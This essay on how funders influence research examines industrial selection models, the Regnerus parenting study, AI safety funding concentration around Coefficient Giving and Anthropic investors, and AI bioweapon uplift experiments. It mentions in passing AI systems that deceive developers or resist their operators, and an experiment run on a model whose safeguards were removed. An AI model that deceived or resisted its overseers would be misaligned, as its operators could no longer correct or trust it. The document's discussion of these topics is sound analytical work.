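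Donors rarely know what each team will find. If this donor ranked the teams by something only partly correlated with their estimates, such as their past public statements, the shift would shrink in proportion to the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the funded teams would average 57.

Whether the funded teams are wrong depends on why the estimates differ. If they differ mainly by chance and the field's average is about right, the funded estimates are too high. But if most teams use a test that misses many of the deaths, the highest fifth of estimates may be closest to the truth.

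### Heart drugs and a model of industrial selection

Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which many hoped would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard had proposed this use but warned that they could make some patients' heart rhythms more dangerous. His group judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle used a surrogate endpoint, the number of irregular beats, which takes days or weeks to measure instead of years.

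Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. Counting irregular beats became the usual way to test the drugs, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

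Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after he began working with industry, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Critics could reply that the money might have influenced these researchers unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which funding can't affect a researcher's judgement. In the model, 20 researchers are deciding whether patients do better with a drug or without it. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, but each researcher's method distorts these rates a little, in a random direction. The model then repeats these steps:

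1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better, usually on 50 to 100 patients.
2. Researchers update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The grant pays for 20 extra patients a round, or 100 in another version.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field. Researchers who test more patients are more likely to be the ones copied.

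If newcomers copy researchers in proportion to how many patients each has tested, grants affect who trains the next generation. Suppose 20 researchers test 75 patients each, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 25% chance of copying one of the five. If the company pays each of the five to test another 100 patients, the chance rises to 44%.

The researchers agreed on the better option less often when the grants were larger. When they all used the same method, the company could not favour any of them, so its money made no difference. Varied methods also misled the group without any company money, because some of them made the worse option look better.

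Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, and the results got worse. For example, a researcher who could test 60 patients unaided would miss the agency's threshold of 75, but company funding for 20 more patients would qualify them. The agency thus added to the company's influence. When it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity, the group found the better option more often.

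### Later models with different researchers and funders

The company in this model knows from the start how each researcher's method will behave, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) models a company without this knowledge. The company funds some of 100 scientists, sees their results and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. It also makes half its choices at random, because a company that committed to its early favourites would miss scientists who suited it better.

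After 400 rounds, the company had often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When their methods varied widely, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. The scientists never changed their methods, so the shift in their views came entirely from which studies got funded.

Adding a second funder that picked scientists at random made it harder for the company to mislead them, because the company then needed more variety in the scientists' methods. The scientists still usually took longer to agree on the truth than with the random funder alone, and in some runs they never did. Both funders could support as many scientists as they liked, so the model doesn't show how much a random funder with a small budget would help.

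Diversity among researchers is still useful as long as no funder can amplify one part of it, even though these results seem to conflict with the common view that diverse researchers correct one another's mistakes. A field in which everyone uses the same method has no protection if that method is wrong. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that competition for grants may make researchers' viewpoints more alike and leave a field open to confirmation bias.

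A funder can also select researchers without relying on poor methods. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that scientists may just be working on different questions. It adds that selection makes selective publicity more effective, because it gives the funder more favourable studies to publicise.

Some philosophers think a funder's values may legitimately affect which research it pays for, as long as they don't affect how researchers carry it out. In *Networks and Values*, Korf and O'Connor (2024) doubt that funding choices stay separate from how research is carried out, because researchers judge new evidence in light of what they already believe, which depends partly on which earlier studies were funded. They also caution that models like theirs don't directly predict what happens in real communities.

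### How far the models apply to a funder with a cause

A foundation could select agreeable researchers in much the same way as a company. Researchers on disputed questions use different methods, and universities reward people who publish a lot, whoever funds them. A mission-driven funder may find agreeable researchers more easily than a company does, since researchers' views on meat or vaping often appear in their earlier writing.

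The models also assume that the funder prefers one conclusion. If a foundation wants to reduce deaths from chemicals and doesn't mind which ones turn out to be dangerous, it has no reason to pick the teams with the highest estimates for any one chemical.

In both models, the funder's preferred conclusion is false. If a foundation favors a true conclusion, the same process could lead researchers to the truth sooner. Selection by a cause funder is therefore harder to judge, because whether it does harm depends on the answer to the question being researched.

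Both models include only one funder with a preferred conclusion. In e-cigarette research, companies and anti-smoking charities could promote different methods, and their effects might partly cancel out. Selection should matter most in a small field where one foundation provides much of the money.

### Three kinds of pressure

In the most obvious form of pressure, a funder tells researchers how to design a study or what to write. Contracts, drafts and emails may record these instructions.

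Pressure from the hope of renewed funding leaves less evidence. The companies funding Winkle cancelled his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. This was selection in his case, because he didn't change his findings to keep the money. But colleagues who heard about the cancellations might have become more careful about what they published.

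Self-censorship by applicants is the hardest form of influence to detect. A researcher who expects a foundation to dislike a certain study may never propose it. The foundation then sees only agreeable proposals and can truthfully report that it has never rejected a critical one. To an outsider, this looks as if the foundation chose researchers who already agreed with it, although researchers have changed their behaviour to suit the funder.

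Recipients may also change their message after a gift without conditions. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes a $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began describing the evidence as "unclear". The timing is suspicious, though a single case can't rule out another reason for the change.

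### The New Family Structures Study

The sociologist Mark Regnerus of the University of Texas at Austin published the New Family Structures Study in 2012. He reported that adults with a parent who had been in a same-sex relationship had more problems, such as unemployment and depression, than adults whose biological parents had stayed married. The Witherspoon Institute, a conservative think tank that opposed same-sex marriage, gave $695,000 for the research, and the Bradley Foundation, another conservative funder, gave $90,000. Regnerus wrote that the funders had "played no role at all" in the design, analysis or interpretation.

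The Colorado Independent's *Widely Cited Anti-Gay Study Meant to Sway High Court, Docs Show* (2013) describes emails and letters about the project that were later obtained through public-records requests. In April 2011, before the data were collected, Witherspoon's president, Luis Tellez, asked the Bradley Foundation for money. He wrote that the first goal was to seek the truth, but that he was "confident that the traditional understanding of marriage will be vindicated". He had earlier told Regnerus that it would be "great" to have the study before major Supreme Court decisions, but that doing it well mattered more.

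These letters show what Witherspoon hoped to find, whereas outsiders usually have to guess what a cause funder wants. Most of the evidence about its involvement concerns W. Bradford Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia. Wilcox directed the Witherspoon programme that conceived the study and recruited Regnerus, and he was also a paid consultant on the study. The Austin Chronicle (2013) reports that he approved budget items on Witherspoon's behalf in September 2010. He acknowledged advising Regnerus on the design, analysis and interpretation.

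Regnerus also asked Wilcox for the funders' views on deadlines and "their hopes for what emerges from this project". The Colorado Independent's *New evidence raises more questions about controversial parenting study* (2012) describes an April 2012 university form to pay Wilcox $2,000 for help with data analysis. A journal had already accepted the paper by then, but according to the form, Wilcox had also worked on "data analysis and structure" earlier.

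Regnerus replied that Witherspoon had not influenced the results and that Wilcox was never its "agent". In 2010 he had told another scholar that he, not Witherspoon, was in charge of the study. Tellez had encouraged him to take ownership of it rather than have someone "dictating parameters". Regnerus also said that his correspondence became public only because he had chosen to release the data. Tellez told The American Independent, a news organisation, that Wilcox had been a fellow at Witherspoon but never on its staff, according to The New Civil Rights Movement (2014).

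A University of Texas review found no inappropriate influence, but a federal judge disagreed in 2014, after Regnerus testified in defence of Michigan's ban on same-sex marriage. In *Michigan Marriage Equality Ruling Repudiates Regnerus “Study” as “Unbelievable”*, Leonard quotes the judge's finding that the funder "clearly wanted a certain result, and Regnerus obliged".

Given the emails, the statement that the funders played "no role at all" is hard to defend. But the emails don't show that Witherspoon or Wilcox asked for a particular result, or that Regnerus would have reported something else without their involvement.

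Regnerus's crucial decision was to compare people who reported that their mother had been in a relationship with a woman with people from families that had never broken up. Of the 175 people in the first group, 90 had never lived with both women at the same time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*. Many had been through a divorce or other upheaval.

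Young and Cumberworth (2025), in *Data Processing Multiverse Analysis of Regnerus and Critics*, reanalysed the survey in 2.6 million ways. In a comparison that closely approximated Regnerus's, people with a gay or lesbian parent scored 0.87 points lower on an index of 29 outcomes. Allowing for how often the adults in each household had changed reduced the gap by about two-thirds, to 0.31, which was still statistically significant.

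The remaining gap doesn't show that gay parents harm their children. Some respondents may have been joking, including a man who reported being 7 feet 8 inches tall, weighing 88 pounds and having married eight times. In the Michigan case, a psychologist testified that about 150 studies had found no scientific basis for thinking that children of same-sex parents fare worse.

Witherspoon's choice of Regnerus was also more complicated than selecting an agreeable researcher, because he had little record on gay parents for it to judge. He thought it had picked him for his "nose for hard data in a politicized arena". Regnerus invited Michael Rosenfeld and Abbie Goldberg, who had studied same-sex families, to advise him, but both were wary of Witherspoon's involvement. Rosenfeld declined after considering the unusual funding, and Goldberg also doubted that Regnerus would use her advice properly.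 A funder known for its cause may lose the advisers most likely to object to a lopsided comparison, even if it wants them.

### Telling selection from pressure

Comparing work from before and after a grant would help with the climate think tanks, and it also works for individual researchers. If a researcher's methods and conclusions stay the same, as Morganroth's did, selection is the better explanation. If they move towards the funder's view, pressure becomes more likely.

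Bertrand and colleagues used this approach on nonprofit organisations. Companies and nonprofits both submit public comments on rules that US federal agencies propose. The team matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with donations by the foundations of large companies. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor company. The team compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair at other times, so a permanent overlap in their interests can't explain the increase.

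The wording of the two organisations' comments was also most alike in the year after a donation. Bertrand and colleagues suggest this could be pressure, with nonprofits changing their comments in return for money, or selection, with companies giving to nonprofits that happen to agree with them about a forthcoming rule. They point out that selection would require very precise timing, because the pattern also appears within narrow groups of issues.

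The change in wording is better evidence of pressure than the increase in comments, since any grant can pay for staff to write more. But neither result rules out selection, and both concern companies' foundations and policy comments, so they are weak evidence of how an anti-smoking charity affects a clinical trial.

Another test compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose a foundation that campaigns against a chemical scores proposals out of 100 and funds those with 80 or more. Applicants who scored 79 should be similar to those who scored 81, so a large difference between the two groups' later findings would probably come from the grant.

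Suppose 35% of all studies of the chemical find serious harm, compared with 60% of those by applicants just above the funding line and 57% of those by applicants just below it who found money elsewhere. The grant would then account for about 3 points of the 25-point gap between the funded applicants' studies and all studies. The other 22 points would come from who applied and how they scored. Some of that could still be self-censorship, because both groups had tried to please the same foundation. The test would also leave out studies that rejected applicants couldn't carry out.

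A foundation could test directly for self-censorship by advertising the same grants under two names, only one of which reveals its cause, and randomly choosing which advertisement each researcher sees. If the two groups propose different studies, the name has affected what researchers propose or who applies. Asking the same researchers to outline a study for each funder would help separate the two effects.

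Renewal rates would show whether researchers have reason to worry about publishing unwelcome results. Suppose a foundation renews the grants of 30 of 40 researchers who published welcome findings, but only 16 of 40 who published unwelcome ones of similar quality. The difference would give grantees an incentive to please the foundation, though it wouldn't show that any of them had acted on it. The foundation might have a good reason not to renew a grant, such as a trial that had settled the question, so a fairer count would include grants to the same researchers for other work.

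Uneven renewal is also a form of selection. In this example, half of the original grantees had published welcome findings, compared with 65% of those renewed (30 out of 46). If researchers tend to keep getting the same kind of result, the foundation's later research will favour its cause more, even if every grantee ignores the incentive.

No study appears to have compared grantees with narrowly rejected applicants, or used renewal rates, to test whether a mission-driven foundation chooses agreeable researchers or presses the ones it funds. Outsiders can compile lists of grants from tax records, but they would need the foundation's own files to learn who applied, how the proposals scored and which grantees asked for more money.

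## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by pursuing goals nobody intended or by helping someone build a weapon. If funders can slant a field by choosing what to fund, AI safety is more exposed than most fields because it is small and one grantmaker supplies much of the funding outside the AI companies.

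That grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

Coefficient Giving's spending has risen fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and Coefficient expects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

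A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation about it.

### Coefficient's share of the money

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder and appears on the list. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

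| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
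| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share. By these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026.

The fall in Coefficient's share may be smaller than it looks. Longview's $200 million figure comes from recruitment material it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was finalising in June, and Longview only the $75 million it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

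Some of the other funders also depend on the same people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from one investor, Jaan Tallinn, but in its main 2026 round Moskovitz supplied $29.0 million and Tallinn $34.1 million. BlueDot Impact, one of the seven smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

Whether to count the OpenAI Foundation is a matter of judgement. It is a nonprofit, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs its work on AI risks. Like the foundation that Philip Morris International paid to set up, it has a declared cause and a tie to a company that the research it funds could hurt. If the OpenAI Foundation is excluded, Coefficient's share for 2026 is again 62%.

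Adding more company money lowers Coefficient's share only slightly, if the count is limited to money offered to outsiders. The chip maker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Mercor, an AI data company, has committed $5 million. With both included, Coefficient's share is 52%.

Manifund's table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their AI institutes. Including this spending could make Coefficient's share of the total much smaller. If the omitted spending came to $2.1 billion in 2026, Coefficient's share would be a quarter.

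Government money is also hard to separate from commercial and philanthropic money. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

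The narrower count is more useful for judging a funder's power over independent researchers, because a researcher at a nonprofit can't apply for the salary budget of OpenAI's safety team. But even it understates Coefficient's importance to anyone who needs a large grant. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, compared with $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Estimates of safety funding depend as much on what counts as safety work as on which funders are included. For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an entry in an online reference work, gives about $50 million for technical safety research and about $63.6 million for a broader category. Coefficient's own figure of $168 million for that year includes security and *fieldbuilding* (training and recruiting people). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for prospective trainees, puts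 the technical team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million, well under half of Manifund's figure of $409 million. Much of the money therefore pays for courses, student groups and policy work, which produce few research findings but influence who enters the field.

### Who depends on one donor, and who refuses money

Several organisations rely heavily on Coefficient. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, raised $50 million from it for two years. Redwood Research, known for work on controlling AI systems that might resist their operators, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a three-year renewal worth $68 million.

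A long list of supporters can hide dependence on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a research nonprofit, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's backers. But a copy of the grant record at Longterm Wiki shows $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient alone. If the announced total includes that grant, as seems likely, Coefficient may have supplied about 95% of it.

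In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

Such limits can leave a group short of money even when Coefficient is willing to pay. Suppose a group needs $10 million but won't take more than half its income from Coefficient. If other donors offer $3 million, it can accept only $3 million from Coefficient and must manage on $6 million. Each extra dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Coefficient, which gives small donors unusual influence. In a discussion of his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, said the need to find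 other donors was one reason good groups still have funding gaps.

Some organisations refuse money from the industry they study. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer for its article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, turns down money from the leading AI companies and their employees. Astralis does the same and also refuses government money. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

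Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI on donations from AI company employees. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, received money from a fund that leading AI companies set up, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

As described, these refusals cover companies and their employees but not investors, so a group could turn down a $1,000 gift from an Anthropic engineer and accept millions from someone who owns far more of Anthropic's shares. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has a similar gap because its main funder is Coefficient, according to a disclosure in the article.

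### Foundations concerned with present harm

The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network pay for work on AI's current effects on workers, civil rights and democracy. None appears in Manifund's table, because people in the field usually reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks. They are also cause funders, and a finding that hiring software discriminates would help their campaigns, just as a finding that AI models deceive their developers would help Coefficient's.

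Counting them would lower Coefficient's share, but only slightly unless their AI budgets are very large. An extra $100 million a year would lower its 2026 share from 54% to 51%.

Funders on the two sides compete for both researchers and attention. Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that bias and job losses deserve attention, but Coefficient plans to keep spending most of its AI money on what it considers the biggest risks, such as an AI system that designs a deadly pathogen. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, works on both kinds of problem. Its programme for online content creators covers the replacement of workers as well as loss of control over AI. The institute made eight grants totalling $7.1 million in 2025.

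Companies also pay for research on present effects. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would give $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problem. A critic quoted in the article wanted governments to do their own research rather than leave it to AI companies.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Some funders of AI safety research have also invested in Anthropic, which builds AI. Moskovitz took part in the company's first two funding rounds, according to Longterm Wiki. Tallinn led the second round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, also invested in that round, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic. Tallinn and Moskovitz also back Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders in Manifund's table. At least five of the 13 funders in that table have therefore invested in Anthropic or have a backer who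 did.

Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. It estimates Moskovitz's whole stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, so outsiders know little about how much he kept.

A donor who gives shares to a nonprofit can no longer personally profit from them, but the nonprofit then has an interest in their price. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for a study that leads to strict new rules for AI companies. If the shares fall by 10%, the foundation has $1 billion less to give away. While it holds the shares, it has a financial interest in the study's results, as a commercial sponsor would, even if every dollar eventually goes to charity.

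In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter arrangement for its own investments. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it now immediately donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that the arrangement is meant to keep Coefficient's policy funding independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect.

This removes most of the financial interest. Coefficient already gives the malaria charity large grants, so if the shares do well, Coefficient could spend less on bed nets and more on other things. The rule also covers only investments Coefficient makes from now on, so it excludes any Anthropic shares Moskovitz still owns.

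Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 made these stakes easier to value and, in time, to sell. A donor can now remove most of the conflict of interest by exchanging shares for a broad mix of investments. Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that many employees must wait until spring to sell or give away most of their shares.

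The offering also created a much larger group of donors whose money came from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. At the spending rate expected for 2026, that would pay for everything in Manifund's table for 60 years. Most of the money may go to other causes, since charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share, but 1% of it would exceed Coefficient's expected AI budget for 2026. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund.

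Safety groups could therefore end up less dependent on Moskovitz and more dependent on the industry they examine. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned stock market listings. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision after moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

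### The charge that the network serves itself

Critics accuse these funders of shaping AI policy for their own ends, but disagree about what those ends are. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said Coefficient won't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to effective altruism itself, which now has many newly rich supporters at Anthropic.

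Nobody disputes that the money has influenced policy. In a 2024 blog post, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. The donation doesn't prove that Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit, because rules that a rich company can easily afford may hurt its smaller rivals more.

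Elmore's evidence for a commercial motive is thin. A funder might turn down a campaign to pause AI because it thinks the campaign won't work or will alienate politicians. Coefficient also says that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, even though it thinks their work could be useful, so some exclusions can be explained without Anthropic's interests. Tallinn's giving is evidence against a commercial motive. His stated priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, all of which could reduce the value of an AI company he helped to finance.

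Berger defends the work by arguing that someone independent has to do it. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he told Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy because governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". Coefficient can also point to its rule on shares and its appeal for other funders. The rule addresses the charge about profit, at least for future investments, but not Shultz's complaint about what these donors believe.

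More donors would answer that complaint only if they chose for themselves what to fund. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and Semafor expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes, along with the OpenAI Foundation. If so, more people could pay for AI safety research while a small group still decides what to fund.

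## Whether AI risk findings lean towards their funders' views

No quantitative study appears to have compared findings about AI risk by funder, although researchers have made such comparisons for drugs and e-cigarettes. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases. A case can show that a funder tolerated an unwelcome result, or that grantees produced weak evidence for a donor's view, but not how often either happens.

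The closest quantitative studies do not measure whether AI risk findings lean towards funders' views. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared citations of papers from top AI conferences by funder, and found that large technology companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examined how funding relates to scientists' use of AI models. Publicly funded papers were 5 percentage points more likely to work with models that anyone can download, but the source of funding explained less than 1% of the variation between papers.

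The best place to look for a lean towards funders' views is research on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because several teams have studied much the same question and their funders had reasons to care about the answer. Researchers try to measure *uplift*, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with the ordinary internet.

### A missing comparison with internet search

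In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of funding research that could reach only one conclusion. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, traced the sources behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, partly because they could help with biological weapons.

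An AI model adds to the danger only if it gives people information they couldn't find about as easily elsewhere. Researchers connected with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran two experiments on what people could learn from AI models. In the first, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. In the second, people with some knowledge of biology questioned a downloadable model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and obtained some, but not all, of the information on the researchers' checklist. Neither experiment had a group that used only a search engine, so neither could measure how much more people learned from the models than they would have from searching.

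1a3orn then listed Open Philanthropy's grants to the organisations and people behind these papers and others citing them. SecureBio had received about $1.4 million, the Center for AI Safety at least $4 million and the Centre for the Governance of AI at least $5 million. With two smaller grants, the listed sums come to about $11 million, less than the "tens of millions" in the post. Most are totals for whole organisations, so they don't show how much went into either experiment.

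The post suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to know the truth and ended up with badly designed experiments through an oversight, or might have wanted studies to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. As with the water filters, a study that always reports danger could still be useful to a donor who wants to persuade a government.

One of the second experiment's authors replied that a search-only group would have made the paper considerably more rigorous. The author agreed that the paper did not show that current downloadable models increased the risk, but still expected more capable ones to do so. The team had discussed including a search-only group and decided against it, but that doesn't show that anyone made the decision to please a funder.

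Another reply came from someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation that received Open Philanthropy funding. They could recall only one project that the funder had requested, and guessed that the papers otherwise reflected what interested people in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, an argument 1a3orn had cited with approval. Open Philanthropy therefore funded work on both sides, although the policy paper cited mainly one.

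Several readers thought the post was unfair to the policy paper, which says in a footnote that it does "not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn conceded that the difference between current and future models needed more attention, but pointed out that the paper also called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable of extreme harm. 1a3orn had also treated the paper as representative because four people in AI policy had praised it, but a commenter noticed that all four were among its authors. 1a3orn openly worried about a ban on open models, and the post closely examines the sources of only one paper, so it can't show how common such weaknesses are.

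Secrecy makes this dispute harder to settle than the one over soft drinks. A SecureBio employee said that researchers in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. They may be right to withhold it, but outsiders then have to trust the judgement of people paid by a committed donor.

### Experiments that included the comparison

The same argument arose on the Effective Altruism Forum over a post titled *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, and a commenter pointed out that a better experiment was already under way. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, was writing it up with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

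*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

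The experiment had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a real effect. The published difference of 0.22 and t-value of 0.49 imply a standard error of about 0.45. The results are therefore consistent with AI making the plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the findings as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues themselves thought that differences between the teams had probably mattered much more than access to AI.

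Mouton and colleagues credited their funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and named no donor. Open Philanthropy was one such supporter. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023, after an earlier gift of $5.5 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both at his discretion. Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risk, but their funding statement does not show whether any of this money reached their study.

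The gifts continued after RAND published the null result. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million in April 2024. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million for the RAND centre whose director had overseen this line of work, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million. This $11 million is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy does not punish unwelcome findings, because the money also paid for other things, such as a training programme and research on China.

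The largest experiment so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks in a laboratory with harmless materials. The main outcome was whether they completed a core set of three.

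| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.) Both groups had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Instead, four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

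So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect.

The paper's wording leans slightly towards danger. The abstract reports the null result first but ends by associating AI with "a modest performance benefit". The discussion says that AI "did improve" performance on one task, growing cells. People with AI finished that task about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates was not significant among all participants (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). It became significant only when the analysis excluded people who had missed too many sessions. This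 is mild spin, if it is spin at all, and the abstract makes the main result clear.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The result these funders would have preferred is hard to infer, because an AI company might welcome evidence that its models are harmless, while a funder of biosecurity work might welcome evidence of a threat. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Employees of six AI companies also helped design or run the trial.

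*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reached a very different result. The study tested 57 novices on biology questions and computer tasks, with no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (2.63 to 6.87). The work came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

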